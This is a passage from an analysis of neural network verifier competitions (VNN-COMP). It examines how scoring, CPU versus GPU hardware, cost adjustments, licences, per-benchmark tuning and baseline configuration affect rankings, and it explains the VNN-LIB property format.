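In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track nine. Seven of those nine moved to the regular track in 2026, including traffic signs, ViT and VGGNet16. The regular track also gained Challenging Certified Training, which was new. Using the 2026 results, one can work out what would have happened if only the 16 benchmarks from the previous year's regular track had counted:

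| Benchmarks counted | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 in the 2026 regular track | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 |
| Without the seven that moved up | 1,682.5 | 1,679.1 |
| Only the 16 from the 2025 regular track | 1,582.5 | 1,592.3 |

Vibecheck would have won by about 10 points, but only because α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on SoundnessBench. Without that error, α,β-CROWN would have stayed ahead by 17 points. The two tools are nearly tied on the older benchmarks, where both can solve most instances, so the newly promoted benchmarks determined first place.

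The division into tracks also affected the ranking in 2025. NeuralSAT came second in the regular track with 1,430.2 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,228.4. Adding the extended track's nine benchmarks would have given NeuralSAT 1,557 and PyRAT 1,736, putting PyRAT ahead. This comparison is a little unfair to NeuralSAT, whose team had signed up only for the regular track and has results on just two of the nine. But NeuralSAT's second place was based only on the benchmarks that most participants wanted, which are likely to be ones their own tools can handle.

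Teams can also influence the total by proposing benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, one of them with outside collaborators, and these seven account for 29% of the available points. They didn't help α,β-CROWN against Vibecheck, which scored 646 points on them to α,β-CROWN's 644. Against PyRAT, however, α,β-CROWN's average lead was 38 points per benchmark on these seven and 16 on the other 17. This may be because the seven are harder or because they suit the kind of method that both leading tools use, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

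### Should there be a single total?

Ladner and colleagues explain that they scale the scores so that all benchmarks count equally, however many instances they contain. This aim is sensible because proposers decide how to divide their time budget, and a plain count of solved instances would give the most influence to whoever proposes the most instances with the shortest limits. safeNLP has 32% of the instances in the regular track, but with scaling it provides 4% of the available points. Equal weights also give developers a reason to support new kinds of network, because solving half the instances of an unfamiliar benchmark earns more than solving the last few of a familiar one.

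The total score gives equal weight to 24 benchmarks, on subjects as different as taxiing aircraft and malware, but no user cares about all of them equally. König and colleagues object that a single total hides verifiers' complementary strengths. nnenum came sixth in 2025, yet it solved every instance on three benchmarks, including all 186 on ACAS Xu, and it needs no graphics card. Someone who verifies small controllers on an ordinary computer could reasonably choose it over tools that ranked well above it.

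ACT came tenth in 2026, but if its ViT proofs are right, it could be the most useful addition to α,β-CROWN for anyone who works with vision transformers. The total score doesn't reflect this, because ACT gets 100 points for ViT and no extra points for solving instances that the other tools can't. The organisers publish every tool's answer on every instance, so they could report marginal contributions or Shapley values next to the total without running anything again.

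## Can tools that run on CPUs and GPUs be compared fairly?

The number of instances a verifier solves within a time limit depends on the machine as well as the program. A CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, has from a few to several dozen cores, and each can run its own program. A GPU, or graphics card, does thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits bound propagation, which mostly involves multiplying large arrays of numbers. Some verifiers use only the CPU, but most of the leading ones also use a GPU.

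### Running times from different machines

Early overviews list running times from very different machines together. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) gives the longest running time from each tool's own paper. Reluplex took 394,517 seconds (four and a half days) on a machine described only by its operating system, Sherlock took 261,540 seconds on a 24-core server, and Planet took 1,955 seconds on a laptop processor. The networks differ too, so these figures don't show that Planet is 200 times as fast as Reluplex.

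VNN-COMP had the same problem in 2020, when teams used their own machines. Memory alone ranged from 16 to 756 gigabytes, according to Brix and colleagues. Tools were much faster in 2021 on the benchmarks shared by both editions, but *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* leaves open how much of the gain came from better hardware.

Some papers still compare their own running times with times measured on other people's machines. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defends this on the grounds that its own machine is the weakest. That machine has a ten-year-old processor with four cores and no GPU, while one rival ran on a server processor with 46 threads and another on a recent 14-core processor with a GPU. If the new tool is still faster, its lead on equal hardware would probably be larger.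 The argument is weaker for programs that use only one core, because extra cores don't help them. And if the new tool were slower, the comparison would not show which tool is better, since the weaker machine could be the reason.

### What should be equal?

Researchers can hold several things equal, and each choice favours different tools.

| Held equal | Tools that benefit |
|---|---|
| Machine | Those that use the parts this machine is strong in |
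| Price | Those that keep all the rented hardware busy |
| Energy | Those that need few watts for each query |
| Time per query | GPU tools, and CPU tools that split one query across many cores |
| Throughput (queries per hour) | CPU tools that need only one core per query |

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduces NeuralSAT, runs every tool on the same machine, with a 64-core processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card. The researchers set time limits of 900 and 1,800 seconds after checking that the rival tools did about as well under them as in VNN-COMP 2022. This check reduces the risk that the time limits put the rival tools at a disadvantage, but CPU-only tools still don't use the expensive graphics card.

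When programs use only CPUs, a limit on *CPU time*, the total time used across all cores, stops extra cores from giving an advantage. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) tests general software verifiers on neural networks written in C, and gives each verifier two cores, 6 gigabytes of memory and 900 seconds of CPU time. A program that keeps both cores busy must therefore stop after 450 seconds. This rule doesn't extend to GPUs, because there is no agreed number of CPU seconds that equals one GPU second.

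The choice between time per query and throughput can reverse a ranking. König and colleagues point out that a CPU tool can run a separate query on each core, while a GPU tool uses the whole card for one query. If a machine costs $c$ dollars an hour and runs $k$ queries at once, each taking $t$ seconds, then

$$\text{cost per query} = \frac{c\,t}{3600\,k}.$$

Suppose two machines each cost three dollars an hour. One runs a CPU tool that takes 320 seconds per query and handles 64 queries at once. The other runs a GPU tool that takes 10 seconds per query and handles one at a time. The GPU tool is 32 times as fast on a single query, but it takes 640 seconds to finish 64 queries, twice as long as the CPU tool. Each query costs 0.83 cents on the GPU and 0.42 cents on the CPU. But with a limit of 116 seconds per query, the CPU tool would solve none of the queries.

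In practice the CPU tool's advantage would be smaller. Cloud companies rent out processors in units called virtual CPUs, each usually half of a physical core, and the 64 programs share the machine's memory. If running the programs together doubles each one's running time, the two tools have the same throughput.

### VNN-COMP's equal-price machines

Since 2021, VNN-COMP has let each team choose from a short list of Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal price. In 2022 they cost about three dollars an hour, apart from one much weaker option. These were the choices in both 2025 and 2026:

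| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory (GB) | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 | V100 with 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 | A10G with 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 | None |

A team therefore gives up half of the virtual CPUs to get an A10G, and seven-eighths of them to get a V100. No team chose the V100 in either year. The next table shows each tool's official rank. "GPU" means the A10G machine, and "CPU" means the one without a graphics card.

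| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, GPU | 1st, GPU |
| Vibecheck | – | 2nd, GPU |
| PyRAT | 3rd, CPU | 3rd, GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd, GPU | 4th, GPU |
| NNV | 5th, GPU | 5th, GPU |
| CORA | 4th, GPU | 6th, GPU |
| Bright | – | 7th, GPU |
| n2v | – | 8th, GPU |
| SuperSimple | – | 9th, CPU |
| ACT | – | 10th, GPU |
| nnenum | 6th, CPU | 11th, CPU |
| SobolBox | 7th, CPU | 12th, CPU |
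| Agate | – | 13th, GPU |

All teams used only CPUs in 2020. In 2021 VeriNet still came second on a CPU machine, but by 2022 the top three all used GPUs. Brix and colleagues conclude that successful tools take advantage of GPUs. The results fit that conclusion, but the strongest teams may also be the most willing to write GPU code, so the rankings alone can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the method.

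PyRAT moved from the CPU machine in 2025 to the GPU machine in 2026, and its score went from 78% to 77% of the winner's. The benchmarks, the competitors and PyRAT itself also changed between the two years, so the GPU may have helped more than these figures suggest. Running the 2026 version on both machines would isolate the GPU's effect.

The choice of machine also doesn't show how much a tool uses the GPU. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's developers told the organisers in both years that only its probabilistic method runs on the GPU and everything else runs on the CPU. NNV therefore had half the virtual CPUs it could have had for its actual proofs. Teams have to choose one machine for all benchmarks, but the 2021 report suggested allowing a different one for each, which would let a tool like NNV use 64 virtual CPUs where it needs no GPU.

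Comparing tools on machines that rent for the same price makes sense for someone who rents computers, but the comparison then depends on Amazon's prices. If GPU prices halved, a GPU team could rent a stronger machine for the same money, and the ranking might change without any change to the programs. Equal rental price also matters less to someone who already owns a graphics card.

The competition may eventually have to change the rule because of cost. The time limits of all benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so running one tool on all of them could cost over $440 at three dollars an hour. The organisers have published their evaluation software so that teams can test on their own servers, and they say this will also make it easier to stop using Amazon. If they did, they would need another way to decide which machines are equivalent.

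### The cost-adjusted comparison

König and colleagues used prices in a different way, to offset the difference between running each query on one CPU core and on a whole GPU. At Amazon, machines similar to theirs cost $0.0464 an hour for the CPU machine and $2.176 an hour for the GPU machine. The GPU machine was 46.9 times as expensive, so they divided the GPU time limit by 46.9, which reduced it to about 77 seconds. A query therefore costs at most 4.64 cents on either machine.

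The CPU price in the cost-adjusted comparison is close to VNN-COMP's, which is 4.7 cents per virtual CPU (three dollars divided by 64), but the two comparisons allow each query different amounts of hardware. In VNN-COMP, a CPU tool can spread a query over all 64 virtual CPUs and gets as much time as a GPU tool. In the cost-adjusted comparison, it gets one core but 47 times as much time as a GPU tool. VNN-COMP's approach suits a user waiting for a single answer, and the cost-adjusted one suits a user with thousands of queries.

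These are the solved counts at a radius of 0.012 after the adjustment. A dash means the researchers didn't run the verifier on that type of network.

| Verifier | MNIST, ReLU (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10, ReLU (of 2,500) | MNIST, tanh (of 600) | MNIST, sigmoid (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,245 | 1,819 | 319 | 306 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,083 | 1,622 | 0 | 305 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,171 | 2,217 | – | – |
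| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 841 | 556 | 581 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 76 | – | – |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 400 | – | 0 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 915 | – | – |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 307 | – | – |

GPU tools come first on the ReLU networks of both datasets even with 2% of the original time. The order of all eight verifiers, like that of the three GPU tools alone, is the same at any GPU time limit from 77 seconds to an hour, and therefore for any price ratio between 1 and 46.9.

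VeriNet clearly performs best on the MNIST networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, but not because of the adjustment, since β-CROWN also solves 319 and 306 of these instances when given a full hour. On the CIFAR-10 networks with these activations, VeriNet solves no instances and β-CROWN ranks first. These results depend more on which networks each tool handles well than on hardware cost.

König and colleagues warn that the analysis rests on many assumptions and is only meant to illustrate the issue. For example, the machines they priced aren't the ones they used. Their factor also probably penalizes GPU tools too much. The GPU machine they priced comes with 32 virtual CPUs, and Amazon has rented out the same card with four for about 53 cents an hour. At that price the factor would be about 11, and GPU tools would get more than five minutes per query. The CPU machine they priced is meant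 for short bursts of work, and Amazon slows it down or charges extra if a program keeps it busy.

Comparing the tools by energy use would give a similar factor. The manufacturers rate the study's GTX 1080 Ti card at 250 watts and its CPUs at about 7.5 watts per core, a ratio of 33. This estimate is rough because it leaves out memory and the rest of the machine, but it falls within the range where the ranking on the ReLU networks doesn't change.

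The factor would matter more on harder instances. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026 deliberately includes 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With a limit of 77 seconds on the same GPU, it would time out on all 18.

In the adjusted results for the CIFAR-10 networks with tanh, β-CROWN's count drops from 497 to 198 after the time cut. That can't be right, because those 497 instances took a mean of 0.70 seconds each, or about 350 seconds in total, so at most four of them can have needed more than 77 seconds. The totals over all nine radii show no such drop.

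The adjusted Shapley values also conflict with the study's own definition. VeriNet solved 1,799 of the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks. At most eight verifiers share the credit for each solved instance, so VeriNet's Shapley value must be at least 1,799/8, or about 225 instances. That is about 9% of the total, but the study reports 3%. The solved counts don't depend on the Shapley values.

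Marginal contributions are the best argument for adding a CPU tool to GPU tools. Over all nine radii, Marabou has the largest share on the MNIST networks with ReLU, 0.44, even with the GPU tools included. That share comes from at most 784 instances, the number that Marabou solved and no other CPU tool did. König and colleagues also analysed VNN-COMP 2022, where the machines cost roughly the same and needed no adjustment. Marabou again solved several instances on convolutional networks that β-CROWN did not.

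### Memory and precision

Memory limits can change a ranking even among CPU tools. König and colleagues limited each CPU run to 3 gigabytes, close to an equal share per core of their 32-core machines with 94 gigabytes. GPU tools had no memory limit beyond the hardware. With 30 gigabytes, nnenum solved 79 more MNIST instances, which raised its total from 1,754 to 1,833 and put it ahead of VeriNet's 1,799. VeriNet ran out of memory on only four instances, so the same increase could have added at most four to its total.

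Whether the larger memory limit is fairer depends on whether the tools are compared on single queries or on throughput per machine. A 94-gigabyte machine can run 31 queries at once with 3 gigabytes each, but only three with 30 gigabytes each. nnenum would win on single queries, while VeriNet would have far higher throughput.

Numerical precision affects speed and reliability. Numbers stored in 32 bits take half the memory of 64-bit numbers, and GPUs calculate with them faster. The V100 runs 64-bit calculations at about half its 32-bit speed, but the A10G and the GTX 1080 Ti slow down by a factor of 32 or more. Part of a 32-bit GPU tool's lead over a 64-bit CPU tool may therefore come from its lower precision. Brix and colleagues found that few, if any, of the tools in the first three competitions guaranteed soundness under rounding, and they consider the problem worse in 32-bit calculations.

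α,β-CROWN can run in either precision. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors only on the CPU, so some of the proofs it produced on the GPU machine in 2026 may lack a guarantee that its 2025 proofs had. A comparison should state the precision each tool used. Rerunning a GPU tool in 64-bit mode would show how much of its speed depends on lower precision.

### Software licences

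Equal machine prices leave out the cost of software. Several verifiers call Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and others need MATLAB. These were the requirements of the top eight tools in 2026:

| Tool | External licence |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | Its own closed-source licence, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi |
| NNV | MATLAB |
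| CORA | MATLAB |
| Bright | Gurobi |
| n2v | None |

Ladner and colleagues' summary table lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, but the developers name Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, in their own descriptions. n2v, in eighth place, was therefore the highest-ranked tool that anyone could install without a special licence. It is a Python rewrite of NNV with an open-source optimiser, meant to make the tool easier to adopt.

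VNN-COMP requires each team's installation script to obtain any licences the tool needs, so licences don't prevent the organisers from running it, but they can prevent a reader from repeating the run. A company may have to pay for software that a university gets free. Some licences limit how many copies can run at once, which reduces throughput on a machine with many cores. nnenum and ACT can run with or without Gurobi, so their developers could easily report both results. For α,β-CROWN, it would help to know which benchmarks need Gurobi and how many instances the tool solves without it.

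### Verifying a whole batch

Brix and colleagues proposed a batch mode for VNN-COMP, in which a tool receives many properties at once and a time limit for the whole benchmark. This is closer to normal use, since people usually check many inputs of the same network. A tool would load the network once, avoiding most of the start-up overhead. It could also give up early on hopeless instances and spend the time on others, or reuse parts of one proof in the next.

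A batch mode would measure throughput directly. The organisers wouldn't need a conversion factor, because both kinds of tool would have the same total time on machines of equal price. A CPU tool could run one query on each of its 64 virtual CPUs. GPU tools could benefit too, since a card with spare capacity on one small network can calculate bounds for several images together. It is hard to predict which kind of tool would gain more.

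The main drawback of letting a tool work on many instances at once is that running times for single instances would lose much of their meaning. A crash could also lose the answers for the whole batch, unless the tool saves each answer as soon as it has one. A separate track for batches would keep the current results, which are still the better guide for someone who needs one answer quickly.

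## Who tunes the tools and the baselines?

A comparison of two verifiers on identical machines can still be unfair, because someone has to choose their settings. In VNN-COMP, each team sets up its own tool, but in a typical paper, the developers of a new tool also set up the *baselines*, the older tools they compare it with. They know their own tool far better than the baselines, and this alone can make it perform better in the comparison.

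### What developers can set

A verifier that uses bound propagation and branch and bound has several settings to tune, including when to switch to mixed-integer programming (MIP). In MIP, the verifier passes the problem to a general optimiser, with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron.

| Setting | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter bounding method | Fewer false alarms | More time for each part of the problem |
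| Branching rule | Fewer parts to check | Time spent choosing where to split |
| Larger batch size | More parts checked at once on the GPU | Running out of memory |
| Earlier switch to MIP | Exact answers on small networks | Timeouts on large ones |
| Larger attack budget | More counterexamples | Less time for proofs |

Whether it is better to split on inputs or on neurons depends on the network. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, so halving the range of every input gives only $2^5 = 32$ smaller boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

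According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once. Larger networks need more memory for each part, so the batch must be smaller. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate's developer reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large networks and did no other benchmark-specific tuning.

How long a verifier should spend on attacks depends on how many instances have counterexamples. On the CORA benchmark, 127 of the 152 instances that the leading tools solved in 2026 had counterexamples, so a long attack could be worthwhile. On ViT, nobody found a counterexample, so any time spent on attacks was wasted. A team that knows the benchmarks can set a different time limit for each, but someone with a new network doesn't know in advance whether a long attack is likely to help.

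### How honest authors get a biased table

Suppose a new verifier A and a baseline B each solve 60 of 100 instances with default settings, and each would solve 70 after a week of tuning. If A's developers spend the week tuning A and run B with its defaults, their table will show A ahead by 70 to 60, even though the two are equally good. A's developers didn't cheat, since B's own developers chose its defaults and tuning A felt like part of building it.

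Much of the bias comes from how developers react to failures. They debug their own tool when it crashes on a network, but may simply count the instance as unsolved when a baseline crashes.

In the independent study by König, Bosman and colleagues, Neurify solved 871 MNIST instances and returned errors on another 1,000, probably because it couldn't read the image format. Solving 131 of those would have moved it past Marabou into third place among the CPU verifiers. Neurify's own developers would probably have converted the images first.

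Comparisons between two versions of the same tool are less prone to this bias. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that VeriStable, their extension of NeuralSAT, solves 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. Three of the four authors had also developed NeuralSAT, so they knew both programs well. The factor of 12 still depends on the instances, some of which come from a new benchmark. They also report that VeriStable outperforms α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, but the bias is a bigger concern in that comparison because other teams built those tools.

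### Tuning for each benchmark in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP lets teams use different settings for each benchmark. Duong and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's competition script customises ten parameters per benchmark. If each had just three possible values, there would be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Trying them all on one machine could take 40 years for a benchmark with a six-hour budget, so developers rely on experience to find good settings.

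Other teams adapt the method itself. NNV's developers choose the first bounding method for each benchmark based on the size of its networks and inputs. SobolBox has a search mode for benchmarks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on the full range of competition benchmarks without tuning. It came fourth in 2026 and solved 83% as many instances as α,β-CROWN, so a verifier can do well without being tuned for each benchmark. The two tools also use different methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

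One result suggests that fixed settings can lower a tool's score. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, NeuralSAT found 4 counterexamples, while SuperSimple found 11 with a standard attack. With a larger attack budget, NeuralSAT might have found the other seven, worth 18 points. Its attack isn't weak on every benchmark, since it found as many counterexamples as the best tools on CIFAR-100.

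A tool run with "no tuning" may still have been adapted to the benchmarks. Developers have to pick default values, and they naturally pick ones that work on the networks they test most often. For tools that enter the competition every year, those probably include the competition's networks.

The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition submission separately from the main version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing competition results. Anyone who uses α,β-CROWN as a baseline and runs the main version with default settings on a competition benchmark may therefore get a lower solved count than the published one.

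The 2026 results allow a rough comparison of α,β-CROWN's standard and competition settings. When Konstantin Kaulen chose the 60 instances of Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN solved 24 of them within 100 seconds and 18 more within 1,000 seconds using its standard settings. If those 18 running times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 10 would fall below 360 seconds, the average limit in the competition. That would bring the total within the limit to about 34, compared with the 38 solved using the competition settings. The difference may be due to tuning, the hardware, or the actual spread of running times.

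### Default settings and outdated versions

König, Bosman and colleagues ran every verifier with its default settings. This treats all tools alike in one sense, but it rewards developers who chose good defaults. If developers expect users to tune a tool for each network, it can perform far worse with its default settings than it would after tuning.

Their study also shows how a baseline can be out of date. It used DNNV as the common interface for the CPU verifiers. DNNV translates a network and a property into the form each verifier expects, and it included an older version of VeriNet.

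On the MNIST networks with ReLU, the outdated version of VeriNet still came first, so a better version would only have increased its lead. On CIFAR-10, it came second to Neurify, with 841 solved instances to 915, a gap narrow enough that a newer version might have won.

New versions may not be better in every respect. The 2024 version of Marabou avoids the false proofs that the 2023 version gave on SoundnessBench, but it doesn't support vision transformers. A paper that used the 2023 version could have reported false proofs as valid. Results for "Marabou" are therefore hard to interpret without a version number.

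### Letting a program choose the settings

Automated algorithm configuration replaces hand tuning with a search. The search program runs the verifier with various settings on a set of training instances and estimates how each setting affects running time. It then tries promising new combinations and drops any that fall behind after a few instances. Researchers then test the best combination on instances the search never used.

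This approach is difficult to apply to verification because a single run can take an hour, and instances differ so widely that settings that are fast on one can be slow on another. One solution is a *portfolio*, a group of settings that run side by side until one finishes.

Portfolios can save so much time because different settings can be fast on different instances. For example, if setting P takes 10 seconds on half of the instances and 1,000 seconds on the other half, and setting Q does the opposite, each takes 505 seconds on average. Running both in parallel and stopping when the first one finishes takes 10 seconds per instance on two cores. That is 20 seconds of CPU time, about 25 times less than the average for either setting alone.

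In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos built portfolios of settings for the optimisers inside two MIP-based verifiers. This cut CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, without changing the verifiers' own methods. Many papers report smaller speedups as evidence that a new method is better. If a new verifier is three times as fast as MIPVerify with default settings, tuning MIPVerify's optimiser might make MIPVerify the faster of the two.

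The gain looks smaller when measured in solved instances. Making a verifier ten times as fast adds only the instances that used to take between one and ten times the time limit. In the GPU comparison by König, Bosman and colleagues, β-CROWN lost only 2 of its 2,247 solved MNIST instances when the time limit was cut by a factor of 47.

*Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) extends automated configuration to the strongest current verifier. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool in the 2026 competition and gives the complexity of configuring such systems as one reason.

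### SuperSimple, a baseline with little to tune

That tool, SuperSimple, first searches for a counterexample with a PGD attack. If it finds none, it calculates bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the straight-line approximations to tighten the bounds. If neither calculation proves the property, it returns "unknown". It never splits the problem. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a graphics card.

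SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 46%. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple, unsat | α,β-CROWN, unsat | SuperSimple, sat | α,β-CROWN, sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| cersyve | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
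| CORA | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Whole regular track | 544 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 1,182 |

Across the track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these benchmarks, years of work on complex verifiers have therefore helped a great deal with finding proofs but little with finding counterexamples. The zero on CIFAR-100 is partly due to the filter that removed images CROWN could prove.

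Kaulen wanted to see how much a non-expert can achieve without a specialised setup or large computers. SuperSimple gives a lower limit, because a non-expert could also run α,β-CROWN with default settings and would probably solve more.

SuperSimple can also help reveal when other verifiers are badly configured. On Challenging Certified Training, NNV solved 3 instances and n2v solved 4, all of them sat, while SuperSimple solved 11. Both NNV and n2v also search for counterexamples, so a longer or better attack would probably have helped them. When a sophisticated verifier solves fewer instances than SuperSimple, its developers should check its settings first.

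A baseline this simple shouldn't replace a strong one in a paper, though. Almost any verifier with branching should beat it on proofs, so beating it is only weak evidence that a new branching method is good.

### Vibecheck and cheap adaptation

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They mostly used the model Opus 4.8. They call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", meaning that people describe what they want and the AI writes the code. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation, MIP and the slope adjustment from α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

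The same two people were also on the team that entered nnenum, which Bak published in 2021. It solved 1,378 instances, compared with 3,108 for Vibecheck. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved 183 and Vibecheck 186. But nnenum runs only on CPUs, and its team entered it in just 12 benchmarks, while Vibecheck was entered in every benchmark. Supporting many kinds of network takes a lot of routine programming, which requires much less effort with an AI coding tool.

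VNN-COMP's benchmarks are public and scripts calculate the scores, so a coding agent can repeatedly run a verifier, look at the failures and change the program. This could improve the verifier in general or just fit it to the competition's networks.

Vibecheck scored well on new benchmarks as well as familiar ones. Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track were new, and Vibecheck scored 574 of 600 points across all six, so it averaged at least 93.5 on the new ones. On Challenging Certified Training, which was also new, it scored 86.8. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all of these. But proposers had published the new benchmarks before teams submitted their tools in July, so developers could adapt their tools to them.

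Trying more settings also produces some gains by luck alone. Assume that $k$ settings are equally good in general, but that their solved counts on the tuning instances vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best of them will then exceed the average by about

$$\sigma\, m_k, \quad \text{with } m_{10} \approx 1.54,\; m_{100} \approx 2.51,\; m_{1000} \approx 3.24.$$

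If $\sigma$ is 3 instances, the best of 10 settings appears 4.6 instances better than average, and the best of 1,000 appears 9.7 better. Both advantages disappear on new instances. Running a hundred times as many trials therefore adds only about five instances by luck, but that is more than α,β-CROWN's lead of two on CIFAR-100. Code written for a benchmark's particular networks is a greater danger because it can add far more.

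Making tools easier to adapt could also reduce the bias against baselines. Authors used to have a good excuse for leaving other teams' tools at default settings, because learning another team's program takes weeks. If a coding agent can do most of that work, authors can have it spend as many hours on the baseline as on their own tool.

### Possible remedies

The organisers list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions. There are several ways to do this, each with drawbacks.

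#### One setting for all benchmarks

This would bring the results closer to what a new user gets, but it is hard to enforce. PyRAT can split on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ones. Such a rule helps every user, so banning it would make verifiers worse. But a rule for networks with exactly 5 inputs and 300 neurons is really a setting for ACAS Xu. Organisers would have to read each tool's code to tell the two kinds of rule apart, and PyRAT's code is not public.

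#### Hidden benchmarks

Hiding the networks until the deadline would prevent teams from tuning their tools for them, but a tool might then fail on a whole benchmark because it doesn't support one operation that its developers could have added in an hour. A benchmark is also hidden only the first time it is used, so someone would have to create new ones every year. The people most able to do so are often participants themselves, such as the α,β-CROWN team, and they would know their own benchmarks in advance.

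A compromise is to publish the architecture and a sample network, then retrain the network with new random seeds after the deadline. Developers could still check that their tools run, and tuning for the architecture would still help. But Le and Cao found that the share of images proved robust can vary enormously between networks that differ only in their seed. Each benchmark would therefore need several retrained networks, and results from different years would be harder to compare.

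#### Equal tuning budgets

Researchers could tune every tool with an automated search, allow the same number of hours for each, and then test on separate instances. Trying 20 settings for each of 13 tools on the whole regular track of 2026 could take about 34,000 machine hours, or $103,000 at three dollars an hour. Tuning on a tenth of the instances would cut this to about $10,000.

Equal tuning time also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A tool with three parameters needs a much shorter search than one with 30, and a tool whose developers have already tuned its defaults starts with an advantage. The search can only change settings that the developers made adjustable.

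#### Settings from the baseline's developers

In VNN-COMP, teams already tune their own tools, and researchers can reuse the scripts that teams have published. A new benchmark has no such script, so researchers have to ask the developers to tune the tool for it. The developers may take months to answer, or may have stopped maintaining the tool. If they help, they should get the same tuning instances as the researchers and no access to the test instances. Otherwise the comparison could be biased towards the baseline instead of against it.

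When the developers can't help, authors can at least check that the baseline reproduces its published results, as the 2023 paper on NeuralSAT did. This check catches wrong settings and broken installations, but only on benchmarks with published results.

#### Default and tuned results side by side

VNN-COMP could run each tool a second time with its default settings and report both solved counts. For all 13 tools in the 2026 regular track, this would cost at most about $5,200. The difference between the counts would show how much of each tool's result depends on tuning by its developers, which nobody can calculate from the current tables. Teams could still choose defaults that suit the competition, but ordinary users would then get those defaults too.

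## Do shared file formats put all verifiers on the same problem?

Before 2021, running a second verifier on a benchmark often meant rewriting the benchmark. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) lists the input formats of 13 verifiers. Reluplex and Neurify had the properties written into their code, so testing a new kind of property on Neurify meant changing the code and recompiling. The ACAS Xu benchmark existed in at least three versions for different tools. Because of its format, a steering benchmark introduced with Neurify had not been used with any other verifier. Across 19 benchmarks, Shriver and colleagues count 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work together, but only 68 did so without conversion.

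In 2021 VNN-COMP adopted two shared formats: ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties.

### A network file and a property file

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show which results each operation takes as input. The file also holds the trained weights, the shape and number type of each input and output, and the version of the operation set (the "opset"). It does not specify how the network should behave.

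That information goes into the VNN-LIB file, a text file that borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for logic solvers. The operator comes first, so `(<= a b)` means $a \le b$. Take a network with two inputs and two classes, and an input (0.5, 0.3) whose correct label is class 0. For a perturbation radius of 0.1, the file looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
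(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The first four lines declare the variables. By convention, names with X stand for the network's inputs and names with Y for its outputs, here the scores for the two classes. The next four lines keep each input within 0.1 of its original value. The last line requires class 1 to score at least as high as class 0, which is the failure the user wants to rule out.

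The file describes a counterexample because a verifier looks for values that satisfy all the assertions at once. The last line states the failure, so unsat means that no input in the box gets the wrong label. If the last line stated the desired result, $Y_0 > Y_1$, sat would only mean that some input in the box gets the right label, which the original input already does. For ten classes, the last line becomes nine comparisons joined by "or", one for each wrong label.

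Small details in the file can change the answer. Suppose the network returns its inputs unchanged, so $Y_0 = X_0$ and $Y_1 = X_1$. The only counterexample is then (0.4, 0.4), where the two classes tie, and the answer is sat. If the last line used `>` instead of `>=`, a tie would not count as a failure and the answer would be unsat.

### What the formats made possible

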